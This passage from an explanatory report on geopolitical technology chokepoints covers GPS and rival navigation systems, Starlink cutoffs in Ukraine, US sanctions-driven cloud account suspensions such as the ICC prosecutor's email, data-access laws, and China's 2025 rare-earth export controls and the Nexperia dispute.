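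Reports from the time contradict much of this. Poole (1996), in *Chinese missiles land 30 miles from Taiwan*, quotes Taiwan's defence ministry as saying that the first two missiles fell inside their target zones, one in the north and one in the south. A third followed that day, and the Heritage Foundation's *China's Missile Diplomacy* reports that all three landed inside the zones. Only one was aimed near Keelung. Tsai and Li's *Chinese Exercise*, which apparently reproduces a US naval intelligence assessment, places the other two off Kaohsiung in the south and adds a fourth launch on March 13. The Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan Port Shrugs Off Missiles Falling Nearby* also places three of the four off Kaohsiung.

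These missiles were M-9s, which probably did not use GPS. FAS's *DF-15 [CSS-6 / M-9]*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes their guidance as inertial, meaning that onboard instruments tracked the missile's own motion. In 2000 it still discussed GPS as a possible future addition, and it described the launches near Taiwan as more accurate than earlier Chinese ones. Selective Availability would not explain a lost missile either, since an extra 100 metres of error matters little to a weapon that typically missed by about 300.

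The Chinese army could still have lost track of missiles that landed where they should, for example if its tracking equipment relied on GPS. But the claim of American interference seems to come from one unnamed man. *GPS & China’s “Unforgettable Humiliation”*, published by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, treats the loss of the two missiles as fact. *Was China’s military modernisation driven by its ‘humiliation’ in 1996?*, published 25 years after the crisis in Chan's own newspaper, the South China Morning Post, reports only "suggestions" that the United States had disrupted GPS. China had already begun work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. Both countries could see the risk of guiding their weapons by a signal that a possible opponent controlled, without first suffering a cutoff.

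### Four alternatives to GPS

Russia, China, the EU and India have each built a satellite navigation system. Their published costs cover different periods and are not strictly comparable.

| System | Work began | Service | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia) | 1976 | Full in 1995, and again since 2011 | Over 300 billion roubles (about $10 billion) budgeted for 2012–2020 | Worldwide |
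| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | Asia-Pacific from 2012, worldwide from 2020 | No official total; press estimates of around $10 billion | Worldwide |
| Galileo (EU) | 1999 | Since 2016 | Over €10 billion by 2020 | Worldwide |
| NavIC (India) | 2006 | First seven satellites in orbit by 2016 | About 14 billion rupees ($300 million) for the first seven | India and about 1,500 km around it |

A country that builds its own satellite navigation system also has to keep paying for it, as Russia's GLONASS shows. The early GLONASS satellites lasted only a few years, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia could not afford to replace them all. By 2001, only about seven of the 24 satellites needed for worldwide coverage were working.

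Unlike GPS, the first version of BeiDou required a user's terminal to send a signal through the satellites to a control centre, which calculated the position and sent it back. China could therefore see who was using the system and refuse them service, but the centre could serve only a limited number of users at once. Later versions broadcast an open signal, as GPS does, although China kept a two-way service alongside it.

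The United States opposed Galileo at first. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers objecting to its planned frequencies. In March 2002 the State Department said it saw no compelling need for the system. The main military objection was that Galileo's encrypted signal would overlap with M-code, so American forces could not jam one without jamming the other. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europe would become a vassal of the United States, first in science and technology and then in industry.

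The United States and the EU settled their dispute over Galileo in an agreement of June 26, 2004. The EU moved Galileo's encrypted signal away from M-code, the American military signal, so the United States kept the ability to jam Galileo in a war zone without losing M-code. Both sides also adopted a common design for a civilian signal, which made it easy to build receivers that used both systems. Europe had changed Galileo's design under American pressure, but it still got a system that the United States could not switch off.

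India's NavIC is the weakest of the four. According to ThePrint, a minister told parliament that only four of its 11 satellites could provide position and timing. ThePrint has also reported that the atomic clock on one of the older satellites has stopped. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position, so if that satellite was among the four, NavIC can no longer provide a position on its own.

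### What changed when receivers could use several systems

Most users did not have to choose between the systems. EurAsian Times notes that iPhones and several other smartphones can use GLONASS, Galileo, BeiDou and Japan's regional system, QZSS, as well as GPS. The open signals are free and one chip can combine them, so a driver in Nairobi with a recent phone might not notice if the United States switched off civilian GPS.

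Even states that never built a satellite can therefore stop using GPS for ordinary navigation with almost no difficulty or expense. Kenya can use Galileo and BeiDou without paying for them or asking permission. Four governments would now have to withdraw their signals for it to lose satellite navigation altogether. But the extra systems give little protection against jamming, because their open signals use the same frequencies as GPS or nearby ones, so one jammer can block them all.

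Timing equipment has changed more slowly than phones. Utilities and phone companies keep receivers for many years, and some can use only GPS. On January 26, 2016, an American error while retiring an old satellite made several others broadcast a correction for official time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. The fault lasted most of a day. Navigation was largely unaffected, because receivers do not use that correction to find their position. But telecoms companies in several countries reported alarms, and digital radio in Britain was interrupted. A good backup clock can cover such a failure for a day or so. For a longer one, operators need a receiver that uses other satellite systems or a time signal delivered by cable.

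The dependence is strongest in military equipment. Many American-made guided bombs and aircraft use encrypted GPS, and allies that buy them need American keys to get its full protection against jamming. EU members can use Galileo's encrypted service instead, but the EU decides who gets access. Britain helped build Galileo but lost its place in the secure part of the programme in 2018, as it prepared to leave the EU.

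### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX can control individual users' access to its satellite internet service, Starlink, which is not possible with the open GPS signal. Each customer has a terminal that exchanges data with the satellites, so SpaceX knows roughly where the terminal is and can disconnect it, or every terminal in a chosen area. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink for communications and for video from its drones soon after Russia invaded in February 2022.

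That September, as Ukraine was retaking territory, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, three people familiar with the order told Reuters (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Reuters investigation. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the outage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. The news digest Particle.news reports in *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive* that drone video cut out, artillery lost targeting support and the encirclement stalled, and that SpaceX calls the account inaccurate.

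If the sources are right, Musk, a private citizen, made a military decision for a country at war. The US government's role, if any, is unknown. Reuters could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk afterwards, and the Pentagon declined to comment (Insurance Journal, 2025). Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon during the outage got little explanation.

A better-known story from the same month concerns Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it, and Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk made the decision in both versions, but in the corrected one he declined to extend the service rather than withdrawing coverage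 Ukraine was already using.

The US government later gained some say over the use of Starlink in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for the service there, which reportedly let the Pentagon decide where certain terminals would work. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing the country to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false.

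Ukraine has also benefited from this control. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry began to restrict Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using. The operator of an open navigation signal could not have cut off some users while serving others in the same area, but cloud computing providers can do so by suspending individual accounts.

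## Cloud platforms: suspended accounts and access to data

A cloud company rents out computing power and software from its own data centres, and customers use them over the internet through accounts. The company can suspend individual accounts and, in many cases, read what customers store. Cloud platforms therefore allow cutoffs and surveillance aimed at a single ministry or official.

### What a government rents

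A ministry that moves to the cloud usually rents several services:

- Storage for its files, databases and backups.
- Computing, meaning servers that run its own programs, such as a tax calculator.
- Email and identity services. An identity service checks who each user is and what they may open.
- Updates, which fix security holes. Without them, software the ministry runs on its own machines still works but becomes easier to attack.

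The identity service is the hardest of these to replace because many other programs rely on it. When an official opens the payroll program, it sends her browser to the identity service, which checks her password and perhaps a code from her phone. The service then issues a digitally signed token with her name and permissions, and the payroll program lets her in. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, does this for programs from thousands of other companies. If a ministry lost access to Entra ID, staff could be locked out of software that Microsoft neither made nor hosts.

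A ministry can copy its files to another provider and redirect its email by changing a few DNS records. To replace the identity service that handles its sign-ins, it has to make every program trust the new service, register every laptop and phone again, and rebuild its access permissions. If it uses 300 programs and each takes three working days to switch, that is 900 working days, or about four years' work for one technician. Administrators usually sign in through the same service, so a ministry that doesn't move until it is cut off may be unable to get its files out.

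### Market shares

Three American companies lead the cloud infrastructure market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, when customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61%. Alibaba of China, the largest company outside the United States, had 4%.

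American companies are even stronger in Europe. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), the same three have 70% of a market worth €61 billion in 2024. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since. Their sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

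According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, Synergy's figures cover rented infrastructure, platforms for building software and hosted private clouds. Office software such as Microsoft 365 is not on that list, so the figures are little help in determining who runs governments' email, the service at issue in the best-known cutoff.

### The International Criminal Court

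The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on court staff who investigate Americans or citizens of allied countries, and sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan. His administration sanctioned eight judges and two deputy prosecutors later that year.

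*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, published by Justice Info, explains that American companies may not provide financial, material or technological services to people under the sanctions. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (De Martin, 2025), which relays an Associated Press report, says court staff reported that Microsoft had cancelled his address. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the second point to journalists (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International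 Criminal Court*). Neither Microsoft nor Smith made clear who had disconnected Khan.

Microsoft's later statements conflict. In June 2025 it told Satariano and Smialek (2025) that the decision to suspend the account had been made in consultation with the court. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct an "inaccuracy" in what he had said about this, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarizes an article by The Register. Microsoft most likely disconnected Khan after talks with the court, but it remains unclear whether the court agreed or thought it had no choice.

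American law may not have required the disconnection. The sanctions covered Khan but not the court, which was Microsoft's customer. Microsoft told Satariano and Smialek that it had since changed its policy, and it reportedly did not disconnect the court accounts of four judges when the United States imposed sanctions on them that June. The judges were under the same ban as Khan, so Microsoft had probably been more cautious with him than it needed to be.

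The judges lost private services too. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, said that her credit cards were cancelled and that she had only limited use of email and cloud services, according to Cybernews' *Dutch tax office ditches Microsoft cloud to use in-house servers*. No European authority had accused Nicolas Guillou, a French judge living in Europe, of anything, but he told Le Monde that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

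The prosecutor's office worked more slowly for the first few months, partly because staff did not know what might break the sanctions. They also backed up evidence in case Microsoft stopped working with the court. But investigations continued, according to Benjamin Thorne, a law scholar interviewed by Justice Info.

On October 31, 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 25, 2026. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* instead cites a TASS report in which a defence lawyer at the court says that Microsoft ended the relationship. In either case, the court, which has about 900 employees, needed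 most of a year to change its office software.

The court also uses software from Relativity, a Chicago company, to store and analyse evidence, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. CNews, citing a draft budget seen by TASS, reports that the court has set aside over €1 million for 2027 to keep its systems running, partly by moving away from services under US jurisdiction. It plans to spend another €140,000 on advice and can draw on a €10 million contingency fund.

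Switching to a European supplier may not be enough. According to CNews, ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. Washington has reportedly prepared sanctions on the whole court, which would bar American companies from supplying it without a Treasury licence. Aliyeva notes that banks and technology companies outside the United States might also withdraw to protect themselves, as SWIFT did in 2018 when it cut off Iranian banks. In an interview with Anderson (*US sanctions*, 2026), Thorne suggested that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", which implies it could treat other institutions the same way.

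### Nayara Energy and Adobe

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat and thousands of petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russian oil. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams messaging service.

Nayara switched to an Indian email provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service by July 30, before the court had to rule, and said it was discussing with the EU how to continue the service.

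EU sanctions cover companies incorporated in the EU and business done there. They do not apply to an Indian refinery's dealings with an American company in India, but Microsoft runs much of its foreign business through an Irish subsidiary, so its lawyers had some reason to worry. Nayara got its email back within about eight days, perhaps because it could sue at home and Microsoft has a large business in India, advantages that Khan lacked.

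In October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop and PDF software, told all its users in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with American sanctions. The sanctions order, which President Trump had signed that August, froze the property of Venezuela's government and barred Americans from dealing with it, but did not ban trade with ordinary Venezuelans. Users had until October 28 to download their files, and Adobe at first said that the order did not allow it to give refunds. On the day of the deadline, Adobe announced that the US Treasury had granted it a licence to continue its service in Venezuela.

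In all three cases a government imposed sanctions, and a company then decided how broadly to apply them. No public evidence shows that an official ordered Microsoft to close Khan's mailbox, told it to suspend Nayara, or asked Adobe to drop Venezuelan designers. Lawyers at a large company have good reason to be cautious, because a sanctions violation can cost the company far more than losing one customer. The Dutch government now talks to the ICC's suppliers to stop them from doing more than the law requires. But a government that wants a customer cut off can exploit the same caution, since a vaguely worded order may be enough.

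### What American agencies can demand

The US government can use the CLOUD Act to get data from cloud companies for criminal investigations, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to get it for intelligence.

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over a warrant that prosecutors served on Microsoft in 2013 for emails it kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not cover data stored abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, requiring providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. To read a customer's emails, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer. A provider can object that complying would break another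 country's law, but an American court decides whether to uphold the objection.

Section 702, passed in 2008, authorizes PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtains the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court reviews the general rules each year but does not approve individual targets, who need not be suspected of any crime. The law's definition of foreign intelligence includes information useful to American foreign policy, so a European minister or trade negotiator can be a lawful target. The US government reported about 292,000 targets for 2024.

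Both laws can apply to data stored in Europe. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examines every request and contests those it considers unfounded.

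Europeans have limited recourse against American surveillance. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because Europeans could not effectively challenge this surveillance in court. The Biden administration then set up a review body for their complaints. It can order an agency to delete data, but it never tells complainants whether they were under surveillance.

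### Who holds the encryption keys

Cloud companies encrypt stored data, which makes it unreadable without a secret key. How well this protects the data from American demands depends on who holds the key. By default, the provider does, so it can decrypt the data and hand it over. Many providers let customers create their own key, but the provider stores it. This helps against outside hackers, but the provider's systems still use the key, so the provider may be able to read the data.

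A customer gets stronger protection by encrypting files before uploading them and keeping the key on its own equipment. The provider can then hand over only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act does not give the US government a new power to make the provider decrypt it. Milward mentioned customers' own encryption to the Business and Trade Committee as a way to protect British government data.

Encryption works well for archives and backups but less well for live services, because a server has to decrypt data before it can calculate a pension or search an inbox. Some newer processors keep data encrypted in memory except inside a sealed part of the chip, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, usually an American company. Encryption also tends to leave metadata exposed, such as who wrote to whom and when.

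Holding its own encryption keys does not protect a customer from being cut off. If the provider closes the account, the customer still has the key but loses the files it unlocks. The customer also needs a second copy of the files somewhere else and a system that can run it.

### Leaving or loosening the dependence

American companies now sell "sovereign clouds", meant to give customers more control over where their data is and who runs the service. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. A German subsidiary runs it with staff based in the EU. Microsoft has set up a European governance structure and promises in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts. Milward said that its Azure Local service can run some workloads while disconnected for a time. These arrangements would slow a cutoff or make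 it harder to carry out, but the American parent companies still own the services and must obey American law. A lawsuit protects the customer only if a judge suspends the order to cut off service while the case continues.

S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, runs Google's software in France and holds SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that limits foreign ownership and control. That should make it much harder for American authorities to obtain the data by legal order. However, S3NS still needs Google's updates, so it could probably survive a cutoff for months but not indefinitely.

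Governments have also begun to buy from European providers. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four six-year contracts worth up to €180 million, according to a Reuters report carried by Taiwan's United Daily News. The winners were Germany's StackIT, France's Scaleway and groups led by telecoms companies from Luxembourg and Belgium. S3NS is also taking part. The contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about a two-thousandth of what Europe spent on cloud services in 2024.

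The report also describes faster growth at some European suppliers. Nextcloud, whose software can replace parts of Microsoft 365, says demand has grown about fivefold since Trump's second term began. Large-scale moves away from the American companies remain limited.

New EU laws may help. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's own capacity, but the European Parliament and member governments still have to approve it. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor, and from January 12, 2027, they will be barred from charging for it. Switching will then cost less, but a ministry will still have to move its programs and identity system.

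Public migrations so far mostly concern office software:

| Organisation | What it is doing | Timetable and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein, a German state | Replacing Microsoft's email and office programs with open-source ones | Moved over 40,000 mailboxes in about six months in 2025; expects to save €15 million a year in licences, against €9 million in one-off costs in 2026 |
| Dutch tax office | Dropping its move to Microsoft 365 and keeping email on its own servers | Email in 2027, European storage and collaboration tools in 2027 and 2028 |
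| Dutch central government | Building an open-source workspace called DAWO | First stable version by the end of 2027 |
| Swiss government | Testing openDesk | On trial in September 2026 |

The Dutch tax office chose Microsoft 365 in 2025 because it found no European alternative. An independent advisory board then criticised the plan's security and its lack of a workable exit strategy. According to Cybernews, the office could change course only because it had expanded its own data centre, and about 5,000 of its 42,000 employees will stay on Microsoft 365 for now. DAWO is at an early stage, with trials in eight municipalities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*. *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Switzerland is testing whether it can do without Microsoft entirely.

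Schleswig-Holstein's figures suggest that email and word processing are cheap to replace with enough preparation. But AI may be drawing customers towards American cloud providers. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes the German translation company DeepL, which had long advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers in Europe. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari explain that its corporate clients wanted fast service worldwide, and European providers could not match Amazon's. They argue that Europe's attempts to build its own AI risk deepening its dependence on American clouds, because demand for AI also brings them business.

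### Would Washington cut off a whole country?

Many experts doubt that the United States would order its cloud companies to leave Europe. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the country has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than making its most profitable companies shut off their services. Milward told British members of parliament that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, "we would not have a business for very long". Leaving would cost Amazon, Microsoft and Google about €43 billion a year in European cloud sales at 2024 levels, and customers elsewhere would have good reason to leave before they were cut off too.

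Selective cutoffs cost providers far less than broad ones. If the ICC paid Microsoft $100 a month for each of its 900 employees, Microsoft would receive about $1.1 million a year, an amount it earns in under two minutes. The United States has also restricted access to particular services. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two AI models, and that November it limited the AI computing that data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

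These cutoffs may do more damage in the long run if they persuade other customers to leave. The Khan case helped start the Dutch work on DAWO, and European buyers now ask about kill switches when they choose a supplier. The worldwide market shows little sign of this yet. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Google's rose by three.

Washington also seems to want to keep the option of cutting off access. Reiners reports that in mid-2026 the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked for guaranteed access to American chips and AI models and did not get it, even informally. If Washington considered a cutoff unthinkable, it should have been easy to promise not to impose one. Although Reiners thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown, he concludes that Washington wants allies to stay loyal to American technology while it reserves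 the right to use its dominance.

Cloud companies' interest in keeping customers protects the EU much better than it protects a small country. A state that spends $100 million a year on American cloud services accounts for about 0.02% of the world market, so the companies could lose all of its business with little effect on their revenue. Such a state would have to rely on other customers being alarmed enough to object, and on finding a supplier willing to take the risk ProcoliX refused.

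## China's rare-earth controls: a chokepoint held by another power

American companies dominate cloud computing, but American factories depend on China for rare earths and the magnets made from them. In 2025 China restricted exports of both, and the United States dropped or postponed several of its own export controls to get supplies moving again.

### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in deposits rich enough to mine. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, estimates that permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest magnets combine neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets working at high temperatures. Electric cars, wind turbines,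 factory robots, data centres and missiles use them.

Rare earths occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them is the hardest part of refining. A refinery mixes the dissolved ore with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, then repeats the step. If each step raised the ratio of one element to the other by 50%, it would take about 17 steps to raise it a thousandfold. Real plants use hundreds of tanks because they have many elements to separate.

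China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the main type of magnet, up from about half in 2005. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), China's refining share has fallen to 85% since 2024 because of new American plants and higher output in Malaysia.

Refining is more concentrated than mining because a refinery needs not only ore but also specialised equipment, experienced chemists, somewhere to put toxic and often radioactive waste, and magnet factories to buy its output. The IEA finds that mineral refineries outside the leading country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. MP Materials, which operates the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, sold most of its ore concentrate to China for years.

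### Two rounds of controls in 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require a licence to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) also covers their alloys and oxides, and magnets containing some of them. It took effect immediately and applied to every destination, so exports to European and Japanese manufacturers needed licences too.

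Exports fell while officials worked through the applications, and China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. Car plants need more magnets for every car they build, whereas a chip factory can keep running for years without new lithography machines.

The licensing process also gave China information. Western companies complained that officials asked for production details and customer lists. These would show Beijing which factories most needed the material.

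The United States and China agreed a tariff truce in May, and Washington expected rare-earth exports to recover as a result. When licences remained scarce, the United States restricted exports to China of chip-design software, jet-engine technology and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Under a framework agreed in London in June, China promised to approve licences and the United States promised to withdraw its countermeasures, which it did by early July. That month, the United States also said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had effectively banned in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets.

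Chinese exports recovered in June and July, but European car-parts makers still found licensing inconsistent, according to Sadden (2026) of S&P Global.

On October 9, ten days after Washington announced its Affiliates Rule, China added five more rare earths to its export controls, restricted refining technology and battery materials, and claimed control over some goods made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Most of the measures were not yet in force, but Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* reports that exporters held back shipments because they did not know what licences they would need.

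Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026, but kept the April licence requirement. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) adds that the deal included general licences for shipping gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, withdrew the threatened tariff and halved an existing 20% tariff that it had tied to the fentanyl trade.

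### When the suspension ran out

On November 9, 2026, China extended the pause by two months, to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths* now lists the rule on foreign-made goods as starting on January 11. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations.

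In December 2024, after new American chip controls, China imposed a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That ban is suspended until January 27, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to the American military remain (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

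During the truce, China also used its controls against particular targets. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June it barred all dual-use exports to ten American companies, including MP Materials and the magnet maker USA Rare Earth. Both are building the supply chain meant to replace China's, so the ban may slow that work as well as punish them.

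### The October rule and the FDPR compared

China's Export Control Law has been in force since 2020. Regulations issued in 2024 let the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) require licences for transfers between foreign countries. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the October rule, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), as the first detailed use of that power. The rule resembles the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) and the rules that accompany it.

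| | China's Notice 61 | The FDPR and related US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chinese rare earths in the product, or Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology used to make it | American technology, software or equipment used to make the product |
| Threshold | 0.1% of the product's value for content; none for technology | None under the FDPR; usually 25% under the separate content rule |
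| Reach | Listed rare earths, magnets, parts containing them and materials for coating chips, going to any country except China | Many more kinds of product, but each version covers only certain buyers or places |
| Enforcement | Declarations passed from seller to buyer, and the threat of losing Chinese supplies | Fines, prison, loss of American supplies and pressure from banks |

The 0.1% threshold is very low for components. A foreign factory that puts Chinese dysprosium into a $500 motor would need a licence to export the motor if the dysprosium was worth 50 cents or more. Finished cars would often fall below the threshold. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies that rare earths make up about 0.05% of that cost.

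The technology clause could affect companies that have stopped buying Chinese material. Under the interpretation in White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, it covers the listed rare earths wherever they come from, if the producer used controlled Chinese technology. An Australian refinery built with Chinese know-how might therefore need Beijing's permission to sell to Germany.

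Two clauses seem to be direct responses to American policy. China would normally refuse licences for foreign militaries, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies, much as the Affiliates Rule would. It would also decide case by case on licence applications for goods used to make chips of 14 nanometres or below, and for research on AI with potential military uses. The ministry could delay the supply of parts to the same chip factories that the United States bars from serving China.

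The two systems differ most in enforcement, because China has no hold over banks comparable to the American one. It can stop supplying a German motor maker that breaks the rule, but it would first have to find out, and the company might lie on its declaration. The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them before it had to enforce them.

### Nexperia

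Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that control electric current in cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent about 70% of its output to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut the wafers into chips and packaged them.

The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. On September 30 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged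 $2B damages* reports that the government accused Zhang of having a conflict of interest and trying to dismiss three non-Chinese board members, and said Europe risked losing crucial technology. The government denied acting under American pressure. A week after it intervened, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and removed Nexperia from Wingtech's control.

On October 4 China banned exports of Nexperia's finished chips from Dongguan. The chips often cost only a few cents, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it. Within weeks Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. China began to grant exemptions after the Busan summit, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order.

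The shortage eased, but Nexperia is still divided. The court measures remain in force, so China's ban did not restore everything Wingtech had lost. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, the Dutch side has sued over a separate supply chain that it says the Chinese side built. Wingtech says the claim is for $2 billion and rejects it.

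Courts in China and the Netherlands now back the side based in their own country. A court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares or assets on November 2, 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the order has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The administrators appointed in Amsterdam are looking for investors. They deny planning to split the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), but Wingtech says they proposed doing so.

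### Did the controls change American policy?

In Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman called the June 2025 framework "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence". The United States had used such chokepoints largely unopposed for two decades, but now it was giving up its own threats in order to protect its factories. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, includes an extract that quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying China had "cornered the market" in rare earths. Farrell and Newman add that the Trump administration is poorly equipped for this contest because it is weakening the agencies that would have to plan for it.

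The June concessions are fairly weak evidence for the article's claim. Washington had restricted software and ethane only weeks earlier, largely to get rare earths released, so lifting those restrictions returned policy to where it had been. Allowing the H20 sales was a larger step, but Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. The best evidence is Washington's suspension, after the article was published, of the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had designed to close a lasting gap in its controls.

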